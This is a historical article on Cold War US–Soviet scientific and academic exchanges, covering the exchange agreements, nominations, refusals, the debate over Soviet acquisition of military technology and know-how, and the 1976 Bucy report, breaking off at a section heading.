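# Cold War US–Soviet scientific exchanges and the technology-transfer controversy

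## The exchanges and the fear of technology transfer

From 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged students, scholars and scientists under formal government agreements. By the early 1960s American intelligence officers were arguing over whether Soviet visitors were taking home knowledge that strengthened the Soviet armed forces. From the later 1970s officials, scientists and universities joined the argument, and it became public. Critics feared what is usually called technology transfer, the passage of technical knowledge, equipment or skill from one country to another, whether or not the giving country wants it. Governments now face a similar question about contacts between American and Chinese specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities.

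### What an exchange was

The main American account of the exchange programmes is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the physicist Dale Corson, who chaired its panel. A scientific exchange usually meant a long working visit. Under the interacademy exchange, which began in 1959, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent each other scientists and engineers for one to twelve months. By 1982 the programme had shrunk to 50 person-months in each direction, or about four people for a year.

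The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), a private American body, ran a separate programme for younger scholars. Each year up to 50 Soviet graduate students and junior faculty came to the United States for nine months to a year. About 90 percent of them worked in science or engineering, while 80 to 90 percent of the Americans who went to the Soviet Union worked in the social sciences or humanities.

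The governments negotiated numbers and fields in advance, so neither side could freely invite the people it wanted. The American academy had little success in getting Soviet scientists it requested by name. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, a critical account from the mid-1970s, called the arrangement a "primitive system of barter".

### What each government wanted

The American aims were mainly political. In June 1956 the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* expressed the hope that contact with Americans would give Soviet citizens facts about the outside world, show Soviet intellectuals how freely their American colleagues could think, and increase demand for consumer goods and personal security. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles defended the policy before the National Security Council later that month. According to the State Department's *Memorandum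 of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he expected such demands to absorb Soviet resources that would otherwise go into the contest with the West. He also told the council that the Soviet government wanted useful technical information and precedents for pressing weaker countries into similar exchanges. He accepted that the United States might have to accept losses in some exchanges to gain overall.

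American intelligence agencies also had an interest in the exchanges, which gave both sides opportunities for collection, the agencies' term for gathering intelligence openly or secretly. When several American scientists who were already sources for the CIA's Contact Division received private invitations to the Soviet Union, the division's chief saw a chance to collect information on the agency's main target. Coriden's *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*, written around 1958 for the CIA's internal journal, explains how officials used the demand for reciprocity to get Americans into Soviet installations that no American had seen before. Coriden also thought that Soviet security officials were obstructing their own side's collectors. Some itineraries took six months to negotiate, apparently because the Soviet officials who wanted American technology could not agree with those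 who feared American visitors.

A few years later another CIA author, McGrath, conceded in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange* that the trade in science was probably uneven. McGrath cited the government's own screening committee, which had judged that the Soviet side could have made a slight net gain in every scientific field except atomic energy, where the United States had gained more. McGrath defended the exchanges as a single bargain, in which Moscow got access to laboratories by admitting American films, magazines and exhibitions, along with more than 35,000 American tourists in four years. This defence depends on the scientific loss staying slight, which McGrath expected because officials tried to keep Soviet visitors in basic science and away from applied research.

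### Why hosts and intelligence officers disagreed

An American professor who received a Soviet visitor dealt with one person and one research plan. A host's motives could be ordinary. Coriden mentions hosts who wanted a foreign name to make a conference more attractive, and others who just wanted to show their plant or university to an acquaintance from a meeting in Europe.

Intelligence officers considered each proposed visit together with the others. In January 1962 the director of the Soviet Academy's computing centre began pressing New York University to take two Soviet scientists for two months. Soon afterwards, as McGrath relates, a Soviet student asked to attend a computer conference in Los Angeles, a researcher from Yerevan sought a long stay at the University of Illinois to study computer technology, and a Soviet education delegation asked to add an IBM site to its tour. The Soviets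 then proposed that an economist, M. M. Golansky, tour places that used computers in economic planning. Golansky was competent in his field but had a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence. Soviet negotiators had earlier refused to include automation specialists in the exchange agreement, so American officials treated the five requests as a single attempt to get around the agreement. They turned down the student and the IBM visit, held up two of the requests, and limited Golansky's tour to a few university centres doing unclassified work.

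The officials' reading was reasonable, though in a fast-growing field the five requests might also have come from five separate groups curious about computers. The conduct of visitors on campus was just as hard to interpret. Six members of the Corson panel with high-level security clearances examined the intelligence files. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reported that some intelligence officers treated long hours in the library, or a lack of devotion to the agreed project, as signs of spying. Most American researchers would have shown the same signs on their own campuses. The subpanel also criticised academics, some of whom ignored security altogether, while some filed reports on visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required them.

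A visitor could also be both a genuine scholar and a collector of information. The National Academies panel advised Americans to assume that almost every Soviet technical visitor had been briefed on what to look for. If so, separating the scholars from the spies would not have resolved much, because the important questions were what the visitors learned and what happened to that knowledge after they went home.

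### The Soviet organisations

Five Soviet bodies appear throughout the dispute.

- The **Academy of Sciences** ran about 200 institutes for fundamental research and was the American academy's partner in exchanges. Its institutes also did military work. Alexander (1982), in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND Corporation study for the Corson panel, put the share that had taken part in military research at almost half, on the evidence of émigré scientists.
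- The **GKNT**, or State Committee for Science and Technology, planned civilian research and arranged scientific agreements with other countries. It also sought technology from Western universities and firms, and the National Academies panel wrote that it turned to clandestine means when legal ones failed.
- The **VPK**, or Military-Industrial Commission, coordinated weapons research and production, and its decisions bound every ministry involved. It also approved what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* calls the "shopping lists" of Western technology.
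- The **KGB**, the state security and foreign intelligence service, collected against those lists and had hundreds of "scientific officers" around the world.
- The **GRU**, the intelligence service of the Soviet general staff, collected for the armed forces.

### The American controls

Classification is the strictest control, because it keeps information from Americans as well as foreigners. Officials mark a document top secret, secret or confidential, and only people with a clearance and a need for the information may read it. The National Academies panel noted that the government could classify only information that it owned, controlled or produced, or that others produced for it.

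Classification left a gap around dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. By the early 1980s companies were paying for research in microelectronics, robotics and cryptography for purely commercial reasons. Much of that work could help an army, but the government had no claim on it and so could not classify it.

Export controls covered part of the gap. They require a government licence to send certain goods or technical data abroad, and they can apply to unclassified information. Under American regulations, a conversation in an American laboratory could count as an export, as could letting a foreigner inspect equipment, if the American knew that the information would leave the country. Published material, open conferences and ordinary university teaching were mostly exempt. The reasoning behind this broad definition was older than the regulations. At the 1956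 council meeting, Sinclair Weeks, the secretary of commerce, noted that the law forbade exporting radio tubes to the Soviet Union and argued that showing them to Soviet visitors would violate its spirit.

American export controls were of little use if the Soviet Union could buy the same items from other countries. The United States and its allies therefore set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for export controls, in 1949. In 1982 its members were Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland. It kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use goods, and the dual-use list caused most of the arguments. Wallerstein, in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes CoCom as a gentleman's agreement. It had no treaty and could not punish members, and any member could block a decision. Sweden and Switzerland, both important sources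 of technology, did not belong.

### Four kinds of information

The Corson panel divided the information in research into four kinds: scientific theory, knowledge of who is doing what, equipment, and know-how. Each kind spreads in a different way, so a control that stops one may not stop another.

Theory spreads through journals, preprints and conference talks, so a government can hardly stop it without making the whole field secret. Soviet scientists also needed Western theory least, since by Alexander's account their own was often as good.

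Knowledge of who is doing what includes a field's main directions and the false steps others have already taken. It is about as hard to contain as theory, and it helps a follower more than a leader. It can also affect budgets. Alexander recounts how a 1977 American magazine article on beam weapons named the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov. Senior Soviet officials noticed, and Rudakov claimed that this secured full funding for a fusion programme they had previously doubted.

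Equipment has to physically cross a border, so customs officers can look for it. Soviet institutes were short of good instruments and often built their own. Émigré scientists told Alexander that a laboratory full of Western equipment was a sign of high-priority military research.

Know-how is detailed practical knowledge of how to design, make or test something. The National Academies panel compared it to a recipe. A published paper may explain why a process works but leave out the long series of practical steps a factory needs. People usually learn those steps by working for months beside someone who already knows them. Soviet engineers had no such teacher when they were told to copy foreign technology. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bomber, and institutes were later ordered to copy integrated circuits. Those involved said that the copying took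 years and delayed their own work by almost as long, although Alexander warns that this complaint may have been self-serving.

Know-how is easier to control than theory because its owner usually has to actively help pass it on. But a nine-month stay in a working laboratory is a very good way to acquire it, so long exchanges worried intelligence officials more than journals did.

### Four steps from an attempt to a military gain

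The panel also divided technology transfer into four steps:

1. A foreign government attempts to obtain information.
2. The information reaches that country.
3. The country's engineers absorb it into their own technology.
4. The country's military becomes stronger as a result.

An attempt to acquire technology may not lead to any military gain, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a Soviet metallurgist spends ten months at an American university with instructions to learn how a laboratory coats metal to withstand great heat. The visitor asks to join the coating work, copies articles on jet engines in the library and requests a tour of an engine factory. An FBI agent who records all this has good evidence of an attempt. But the host may limit the visitor to theory, so the visitor never learns the furnace temperatures and timings. If the visitor does learn them, the institute at home may have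 no suitable furnace, or its report may never reach the bureau that designs engines. Even if coated blades do go into Soviet engines, the aircraft may perform no better, or the bureau might have found the same coating a year later without help.

Suppose further that each of the last three steps succeeds half the time. Then only one attempt in eight produces a military gain, and an agency that counts every attempt as a gain will overstate the gains eightfold. The one success may still be serious, and the visitor's file may contain no evidence of it. To prove the fourth step, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory into a particular Soviet weapon, and do so often enough to support a general conclusion. The panel found only fragmentary evidence of military gains, though it found plenty of evidence of attempts.

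The Soviet system made the third step difficult. A new technology might start in an Academy institute, move to a ministry's institute, then to a design bureau and finally to a factory, each with its own managers and incentives. According to Alexander, Russians joked that ministries were harder to negotiate with than hostile countries. Weapons designers could not rely on new suppliers and preferred parts they already knew. Still, the VPK could force organisations to cooperate, and newer weapons needed more science. The T-64 tank of the late 1960s had a new engine, armour and fire-control system, after decades in which Soviet tanks had changed only gradually. Alexander concluded that Soviet scientists' contacts with the West were more likely to help the Soviet military than they had been twenty years earlier.

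### The question in dispute

Critics argued that the danger was growing. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in January 1982 that the exchanges had mostly not been reciprocal, and that Moscow used them in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to gather military technology. The National Academies panel traced the alarm to several changes: the American lead in some weapons seemed to be shrinking, weapons depended more on recent research, more of that research was dual-use, and the détente of the 1970s had opened new channels to the East. On this view, waiting for proof of the fourth step would be reckless, because the proof would come only after the Soviets had built a better weapon.

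Defenders of the exchanges answered that controls also do harm. Researchers who cannot talk freely repeat each other's work and miss each other's errors, and good students may avoid a restricted field. The panel cited the transistor, which American engineers discussed openly in the early 1950s, before the United States went on to lead the world in electronics. Restrictions on Soviet visitors would also invite retaliation against Americans in the Soviet Union. The Americans' visits trained specialists on Soviet society and yielded reports on Soviet military technology.

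Alexander proposed a test that both camps could have accepted. Control makes sense if the information can be controlled, if it would help an adversary in a way that matters to American defence, and if preventing that help is worth more than the damage to American research. In 1982, nobody could apply this test to the exchanges because nobody had estimates of how much of the Soviet military's gain from the West had come through them, or of how much the United States would have lost by stopping that transfer.

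## The exchanges from the 1958 agreement to the end of détente

### Negotiating the agreement

The exchange agreement grew out of the Geneva conferences of 1955, where the Western powers proposed wider contacts with the Soviet Union. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), Soviet diplomats rejected multilateral schemes but suggested turning some of the proposals into bilateral programmes. The Hungarian uprising of 1956 then suspended the few existing exchanges. In October 1957 William Lacy, the State Department's special assistant for East–West contacts, opened talks in Washington with the Soviet ambassador, Georgi Zarubin. They signed an agreement on 27 January 1958.

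The Soviets at first offered to exchange only five students. Shortly before the signing, Dulles reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Dulles to President Eisenhower* that American negotiators had raised this to 20 in the first year and 40 in the second. The Soviets had also wanted to place their students in groups they chose, which Dulles thought was meant to make the students watch each other, but the Americans won the right to spread them out. Eisenhower hoped for much larger numbers and later suggested inviting up to 10,000 Soviet students for a year of college. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, Dillon thought the public would welcome the offer, but worried about its effect on other countries that already wanted to send more students than they could.

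Soviet officials were more interested in long technical visits. Before the talks they had suggested stays of three to six months, much longer than earlier visits. According to a committee report in the CIA's files, the suggestion had no immediate result in industry.

The final text provided for student exchanges between American universities and the universities of Moscow and Leningrad. It left the two academies of sciences to work out their own programme, as the Soviet side had asked. Medical scientists in eight fields would travel in delegations of five or six for two to six weeks. The agreement did not cover atomic energy.

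American universities learned little about the talks while they were going on, because both governments feared that publicity would spoil them. The State Department once proposed exchanging 100 young scholars a year without asking the universities whether they could manage it. The historian Robert Byrnes makes this complaint in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. He helped found the Inter-University Committee, the group of American universities that ran the main programme until 1969, so he knew the exchanges firsthand and had his own record to defend.

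American universities had expected to make their own arrangements with Moscow and Leningrad, as Friendly told Harvard's readers in *United States Approves Student, Faculty Exchanges with USSR*, but they found out too late that they would be dealing with the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education. The ministry controlled the Soviet universities, which mainly taught, and had almost no influence over the Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did most Soviet academic research. As a result, the institutes most useful to young Americans stayed largely closed to them, while Soviet visitors went to the universities where Americans did most of their research. The American side tried for years to change this, but of the 52 Americans the ministry accepted for 1975–76, Byrnes counted only one in an Academy institute.

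The two governments had also signed the agreement before the American agencies had settled who would watch the visitors. Carey (1958), in *East-West Exchange Program*, forwarded a memorandum by Lacy on the problem to the CIA's director. The attorney general had refused to let the Justice Department keep Soviet visitors under surveillance, and the CIA had refused any internal security duties. The State Department attached sponsors, interpreters and tour directors to official delegations, but Lacy called this at best an "alarm system" that would alert the Justice Department to suspicious behaviour. Visitors who came on private invitations had no sponsor.

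### How long the agreement lasted

Accounts differ on when the Lacy–Zarubin agreement ended. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research organisation, says it governed exchanges from 1958 to 1973, while other accounts treat it as lasting through the 1970s or until the end of the Soviet Union.

Lacy and Zarubin signed their agreement on 27 January 1958, and it took effect the same day, according to the *Cultural, technical, and educational exchanges* entry in the US government's Monthly Catalog. It covered two years. In November 1959 The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported its extension for two more, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the renewal describes a new agreement for 1960–61. The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1965) lists a separate agreement for 1964–65. The Lacy–Zarubin agreement therefore covered only 1958 and 1959, though people later used its name for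 the whole series.

The series of agreements ran through 1979, according to a government background paper in the Reagan Library. The date of 1973 probably comes from the last regular signing, when Nixon and Brezhnev also extended the arrangements to the end of the decade. Talks on a further renewal broke down in late 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended them. The two governments did not reach another general agreement until 1985, although some exchanges continued without one.

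| Signed | Time spent negotiating | Main changes for scholars |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1958 | Three months | First student exchange; academies to arrange their own programme |
| 21 November 1959 | Two weeks | Larger programmes; direct links between four pairs of universities |
| March 1962 | Five weeks | General increase of almost 15 percent; new programme for senior scholars |
| February 1964 | Seven weeks | Substantial cuts in academic programmes |
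| March 1966 | – | Further cuts; end of the lecturers' programme |
| 15 July 1968 | – | Further cuts, after the Soviet draft arrived eight months late |
| 10 February 1970 | One week | Partial recovery |
| 11 April 1972 | – | Professors to teach full courses; young Americans could bring children |
| 19 June 1973 | – | "At least forty" young scholars a year from each side |

In *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, Byrnes argued that the numbers followed political relations by about two years, so the exchanges reflected changes in those relations more than they caused them. The decline of the 1960s mostly fits this, but Byrnes blamed it partly on the fall of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who lost power eight months after the first of the reduced agreements. At least part of the first cut was an American protest. Byrnes recorded that in the 1964 talks the Committee itself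 cut the main programme from 50 places to 40, because the ministry had turned down too many Americans and kept the rest in two cities.

### Nomination and placement

The Inter-University Committee began in 1956 by giving American scholars grants for thirty-day trips. It took on the exchange of young scholars in 1958 and handed its work to IREX in May 1969. The procedure stayed much the same under both organizations.

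A team of scholars interviewed Americans who applied to the Committee and asked about any government employment, especially in intelligence. Those selected signed a pledge to do nothing in the Soviet Union except study. According to Byrnes, no government official ever saw an application, and the Committee banned all contact between participants and intelligence agencies, because one spy could have ended the programme.

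On the Soviet side, the ministry chose the participants. It apparently asked for candidates in fields the government wanted to develop. Several Soviet participants told Byrnes they had never applied and had not known they were nominated.

The two sides then exchanged lists and met to settle placements. The Committee could not assign Soviet scholars to American universities, so it had to find each one a willing university with someone able to supervise the work. Poor Soviet paperwork often made this hard. One Soviet historian asked to work at Columbia with Henry Steele Commager, who had left in 1956, and at Harvard with Samuel Eliot Morison, who had retired the same year. The historian also asked to work at the Library of Congress, which the application listed as being in New York. The first fifteen Soviet participants arrived in November 1958 on three days' notice, and none matched the descriptions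 the ministry had sent.

The ministry assigned Americans to a university, sometimes without telling their supervising professor. By 1969 the Committee had placed Soviet scholars at 62 institutions in 34 cities, while all but eleven Americans had gone to Moscow or Leningrad. Most Americans had asked for those two cities, which had the best libraries and archives. But those who wanted to go elsewhere, for example to study Ukrainian literature in Kiev, usually could not.

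The governments also tried direct links between universities. The 1959 agreement paired Harvard with Leningrad, Columbia with Moscow, Yale with Kiev and Indiana with Tashkent. The Harvard Crimson reported that Leningrad's first list of professors for Harvard gave only names and general fields. Harvard had to write back to ask what the professors wanted to do. The Tashkent delegation took a taxi from Chicago to Bloomington, Illinois, before reaching Bloomington, Indiana. They arrived without money on a football weekend, when no hotel rooms were free. A deeper problem was that the Soviet universities could decide nothing without the ministry. Harvard found out by accident that its president's letters to the rector in Leningrad went first to the ministry, which did not always pass them on. The partners gave up the links in 1962.

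### Refusals and bargaining

Each government could refuse the other's nominees. From 1958 to 1969 the Soviet side turned down 55 of the 390 young scholars nominated by the Americans, or 14 percent. Over the same years the State Department refused 47 of 457 Soviet nominees, and American universities could not take another 39, mostly because no one on their faculties could supervise the project, such as one on the construction of railway engines. Together these 86 made up about 19 percent of the Soviet nominees, so by this measure the American side was no more open than the Soviet side.

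The reasons differed, however. The State Department consulted the Defense Department and refused people in fields such as computer technology, microelectronics and gas dynamics at very high speeds. An American would often have needed a security clearance to do the same work. The State Department also used visas to enforce other parts of the agreement. When the Soviet Union refused to exchange delegations in computing, for instance, the department refused a Soviet computer specialist who had applied through the scholarly programme. The Soviet government never protested against such decisions.

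The Soviet refusals mainly concerned politics. The ministry turned down projects on the Communist Party, foreign policy, religion and national minorities, sometimes even when they dealt with the nineteenth century. It refused five of the twelve Americans who wanted to study the Soviet economy, while the Committee placed all 26 Soviet economists with similar interests. The ministry advised one American who wanted to study land rent on collective farms to read Khrushchev's speeches instead.

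The Committee answered refusals by bargaining one for one. In 1961, after rejecting an American nuclear physicist, the ministry nominated two of its own. The Committee offered to take both if the ministry would accept one American the following year. The ministry did not answer, so the Committee refused both. In 1963 the two sides each blocked three scholars in similar fields, and none of the six travelled. A trade worked in 1965, when each side admitted a mathematical economist, but the ministry turned down a similar offer in 1969. Small disputes over money were easier to win. In January 1975 the ministry wanted to charge American couples an extra 30 roubles a month for their rooms. IREX said it would cut its spending on Soviet participants by the same amount, and the ministry backed down.

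In 1962 American universities declined to close their campuses to scholars from Soviet institutes that excluded young Americans, although doing so was probably their strongest means of pressure. They also never considered barring Soviet scholars from studying recent American history. Byrnes thought that copying Soviet restrictions would betray American values and harm the United States more than the Soviet Union. Without such restrictions, the Committee had few ways to press for better access short of ending the exchange.

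The inequality continued after arrival. An American who wanted to travel for research needed approval from an academic adviser, the university's foreign student office, the police and the state tourist agency. One participant spent more than 40 hours getting permission for a trip from Moscow to Leningrad that the ministry had already approved. Soviet participants in the United States had to give the State Department four working days' notice of trips beyond 25 miles. In July 1962 the department opened all closed areas to them, except for some sensitive installations and conferences. Some Soviet participants bought used cars and toured the country.

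### Who paid

The Ford Foundation was the largest donor to the Committee and IREX, giving them almost $7 million between 1953 and 1974, while the State Department gave somewhat less than $5 million. The department paid 4 percent of the Committee's budget in 1958–59, and about a third from the early 1960s until 1974. By then Ford was withdrawing its support, and Byrnes expected the department to pay more than half of IREX's budget for 1976–77. He feared that IREX would become an instrument of the government.

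Governments, foundations and universities on the American side spent a small sum, less than $50 million in 17 years, on academic exchanges with the Soviet Union and all of Eastern Europe. The host universities also had other costs. Soviet scientists needed laboratory space, and their special equipment and materials cost $35,000 in 1965.

### The interacademy exchange

Senior scientists mostly travelled under the separate agreement between the two academies. Detlev Bronk, the president of the American academy, was reluctant to sign one because he thought scientists should be free to travel without any organisation arranging it. He also saw that his own academy, an honorary and advisory body, had no laboratories to match the Soviet institutes. The Soviet Academy picked fields where Soviet science was weak and sent people abroad to learn them, while the American academy helped any competent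 scientist who wanted to go.

Bronk signed on 9 July 1959. The text, which the National Research Council has reprinted, set up three kinds of visit for 1959 and 1960:

- About 20 prominent scientists from each side would lecture and observe research. At least half of them had to be members of the academies.
- Eighteen Soviet and 17 American scientists would each spend a month looking at research, with 14 fields on each side's list.
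- Six scientists from each side would do research for five or six months each, or 32 months in total.

The sending academy paid scientists' salaries and international travel, and the host provided free lodging, medical care, laboratory access and research materials. The sending academy had to give three months' notice, listing the scientist's interests and the institutions he or she wished to visit, so the host had time to object.

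An appendix lists what each side wanted to see. Six of the 14 subjects for short visits appear on both lists, including radio astronomy, solid-state physics and organ transplantation. The Soviets also asked for automatic control, gas dynamics and the latest American spectroscopic instruments, and for longer stays in information theory and metallurgy. The Americans asked for subjects such as cosmic rays, weather prediction, solar physics and the conditioned reflexes of primates. The Soviet choices were also mostly ordinary science, but several had obvious uses in aircraft and missiles. From 1964, at American insistence, the agreements no longer named the fields in advance.

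Figures suggest that this exchange had grown by the mid-1970s, although Byrnes wrote that its size hardly changed after the early 1960s. The 1962 agreement allowed each side 180 person-months over two years, or 90 a year. By the mid-1970s, according to the National Research Council, the exchange had reached 167 person-months a year in each direction, equivalent to about 14 people staying for a full year. It fell to 50 in the early 1980s because the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme, had its budget cut.

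### How many people went, and what they studied

From 1958 to 1975, more than a thousand American scholars went to the Soviet Union for two months or more. About 650 were young scholars in the main programme, over 200 were language teachers on summer courses, and about 300 were senior scholars. About as many Soviets came to the United States. In most of those years, the United States had more students from Iceland than from the Soviet Union.

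The main programme's quota had risen to 50 places a year by the early 1960s. The Committee placed 47 Soviet scholars in 1961–62 and 46 the year after. The American group of 1963–64, with 50 people, was the largest of the decade. Numbers then fell, and only 29 Soviet scholars took part in 1969–70. The American group had 35 people in 1971–72, 39 in 1972–73 and 38 in 1973–74. It returned to 50 in 1974–75 and rose to 52 a year later.

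The Americans and Soviets in the main programme differed in age and field. The Americans were 26 on average and the Soviets 34. As in the early 1980s, most of the Soviets worked in science or technology, while most of the Americans studied history, literature or government. In 1969–70 all the Soviets were scientists. In the first seven years the Committee sent 83 historians to study Russian history, while the ministry sent 17 to study American history.

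Soviet policy explains only part of this. Few American scientists knew Russian, and most thought that the United States was ahead in their fields and that they could learn what they needed from journals. Scholars of Russia, by contrast, needed Soviet archives and libraries and the experience of living in the country. The State Department, under pressure from Congress, urged the Committee to give half of the American places to scientists and to hold the Soviets to the same share. The Committee refused because it objected to quotas on principle and doubted that it could find enough qualified American scientists who wanted to go.

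Representative Michael Feighan of Ohio was among the early critics of the exchange in Congress. He said that the Soviet Union was "penetrating into the vitals of our scientific life" while American students lived in isolation in Moscow, and he wanted to reduce the exchange or end it.

Public opinion was divided in a similar way. In a Louis Harris poll announced on 15 December 1963, 69 percent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars and 24 percent opposed it. Only 34 percent approved of exchanging scientists and engineers, and 54 percent opposed it. But most of the young scholars the Soviet Union sent were scientists and engineers. Many respondents had probably pictured students of language and history, so the 69 percent figure may be a poor measure of support for the actual programme.

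### The agreements of the 1970s

During détente, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, made scientific cooperation central to the effort to improve relations. The two governments signed 11 agreements in science and technology, by the National Research Council's count, on subjects such as health, the environment, agriculture, transport, oceanography and atomic energy. The older programmes had sent individuals to work in a foreign institution for months. Under the new agreements, joint committees of officials and scientists from both countries chose problems and set up joint groups to work on them.

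Medical exchanges were the most developed. Doctors had been visiting each other since 1958, and 70 delegations had travelled by 1972. In February 1972 the governments created a joint committee on cancer, heart disease and environmental health. Its subcommittees picked research topics and formed teams from both countries. To make their results comparable, the teams wrote a bilingual glossary and agreed on common procedures and criteria before exchanging research materials. At the Moscow summit in May, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year health agreement. By September 1973 the health ministries had a direct telex line, and in 1975 Soviet doctors visited the National Institutes of Health almost every week.

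The general agreement on science and technology, also from May 1972, had a joint commission with working groups in about a dozen fields. The agreement produced many meetings but little research. About 150 scientists took part in working groups in 1973, but three years after the signing only one American had begun research in the Soviet Union under the agreement. Byrnes, writing in the mid-1970s, described the joint research programmes as "all potential and little performance as yet."

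Some exchanges did better later. The academies took charge of the physics programme and kept leading physicists in contact for more than ten years. Cooperation in atomic energy began with a small memorandum in November 1959, but the Soviet government let it lapse in the later 1960s. In 1970–71 American and Soviet teams worked together for several months at the Serpukhov accelerator near Moscow, and in 1972 at the National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois. Byrnes thought these projects had little significance. But three decades later the National Research Council credited the atomic energy agreement of the détente years with hundreds of scientifically important exchanges.

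The new contacts also made scholarly exchange a smaller part of Soviet travel to the United States. By a Soviet count, 9,600 Soviet citizens visited in 1973, most of them officials. The main programme for young scholars brought about 40 a year. Byrnes described hundreds of Soviet officials and commercial representatives flooding American research and industrial sites. Scholars stayed much longer than most of these visitors, so a head count understates their opportunities to learn. Still, scholarly exchange was only one of many channels through which the United States could lose technology in the mid-1970s.

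### Who gained

Byrnes set out the case that the Soviet Union gained more. In his concluding chapter he wrote that exchanges with the West had given it useful knowledge ranging from polio vaccines and econometrics to electronics, oil drilling and biochemistry. He reported that American scientists agreed the Soviet side learned far more from the joint research agreements of the 1970s. Equal quotas did not prevent this because they were set in people and months, so a Soviet engineer in an open American laboratory and an American historian waiting for access to an archive each took up one place.

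The Soviet government could also influence American scholarship. The Committee nominated nobody to study Soviet foreign policy or relations between the party and the government, because the ministry would have refused them. Young scholars chose safer subjects, and 24 of the 38 Americans accepted in 1973–74 were working on the period before 1917. Byrnes feared that the effect would last, since professors tend to train students in their own subjects.

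The Soviet government expelled seven of the 320 young Americans who took part in the exchanges between 1958 and 1969. Another 18 left early after the KGB targeted them. In several of these cases, the KGB staged a compromising incident and then demanded information about the embassy or other Americans. Such cases became much rarer after 1969.

Byrnes thought the greatest harm was moral, because the agreements gave respectability to a government that jailed historians and drove independent scientists from their posts. The dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn supported negotiations to prevent war but urged the West not to give scientific and technological help to a government that denied its citizens their rights.

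The United States benefited most in the study of the Soviet Union itself. In 1955 only a dozen American scholars had lived and studied there. Twenty years later a large group of American specialists had done so, and about 80 percent of the participants in the academic programmes worked in some branch of Russian studies. They generally came home more critical of the Soviet system but with a more concrete idea of how it worked. Soviet officials may have gained something similar. By July 1964 seven former exchange scholars were working in the United States for the Soviet embassy, the Soviet mission to the United Nations or the Soviet press. Byrnes counted this as partly an American gain, because he thought it better for Moscow to have informed observers.

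American scientists benefited too, especially in mathematics and basic physics. In medicine, they learned from Soviet research on hypertension, immunology and blood diseases. They also got a realistic picture of how good Soviet science was and how it was organised, which was hard to get from journals.

The political benefits are more doubtful. Byrnes argued that Soviet scientists who had contact with the West became some of the strongest critics of the Soviet system, and that Soviet leaders therefore had to choose between technical progress and ideological control. But he also cautioned that Peter the Great had borrowed Western shipbuilding and gunnery without adopting Western political institutions, and that Russia had remained an autocracy.

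Despite his criticisms, Byrnes wanted the exchanges to continue. He proposed using Soviet interest in advanced American technology as leverage, granting access only as the Soviet Union allowed freer movement of people and ideas. He admitted that this would give Washington more control over scholarship, which he opposed. The universities faced the same difficulty throughout. To bargain effectively with the centralised Soviet government, they had to act together and work closely with their own government, and in doing so they gave up some of the independence they were trying to protect.

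In December 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton judged the academy's own exchange more favourably, using surveys of more than 100 American participants. According to the National Research Council's summary, the panel thought that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, but expected the balance to become more equal. It found substantial scientific benefits for the United States, but put more weight on less tangible gains, such as keeping up with Soviet science and bringing Soviet scientists into the international community. The academy could also use the exchange to raise human rights cases.

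The panel was not very worried about the transfer of sensitive technology, because the programme concentrated on basic research. This argument was reasonable for most of the visits, but it was weakening as the programme slowly expanded, at Soviet urging, into engineering and industrial applications. The surveys could not settle the matter, because the American participants knew what they had taught and learned but not what Soviet institutes later did with the knowledge.

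## The Bucy report of 1976 on controlling know-how

In the mid-1970s American export officials concentrated on products. When a firm wanted to sell a computer or machine tool to a communist country, they compared the product's specifications and the buyer's stated purpose with possible military uses. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (4 February 1976) argued that this focus on products was mistaken. Most people call it the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments, who chaired the group of executives and officials that prepared it to advise the Pentagon. The report dealt with industrial trade, but officials soon applied its theory of how technology moves between countries to scientific exchanges as well.

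### The task force and its instructions

Bucy's task force was part of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technical questions. The task force had 15 members, including its secretary. Six worked for companies, two of them for Texas Instruments. The others came from the Defense and Commerce departments, the CIA and the White House. Bucy had told Congress that he hoped to include universities, but *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) reports that none took part.

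Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as computer chips. Most members were senior people in industry, including Gordon Moore of Intel. The subcommittees submitted their findings in August 1975, and the task force based its report on them.

The Pentagon had asked for a list of every field that needed the greatest possible protection, and for a study of technology passing to allies and neutral countries. But the task force covered only its four industries, considered other Western countries only as routes to communist ones, and looked only at the kinds of transfer that industrial firms encountered in their business. Bucy wrote that studying more industries would not change the basic findings, but the task force did not test this.

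After two years of work, the task force reached conclusions close to what Bucy had told Congress in 1974, that many product sales had no military significance but almost every sale of know-how increased a communist country's capacity to make war. Bucy also had commercial reasons for this view. He told senators that market share was the only adequate payment for know-how in high-technology industries, and he warned against training state-owned competitors that did not need to make a profit. R. Carrick, who wrote about East–West technology transfer in 1978, suspected that the task force had disguised disputed economic views as strategy.

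Freer product sales and tighter control of know-how would certainly have suited Texas Instruments, but people who ran factories were also well placed to understand how factories acquire it. They relied mainly on their own experience, and the report does not trace any transfer to a Soviet weapon.

### Why know-how came first

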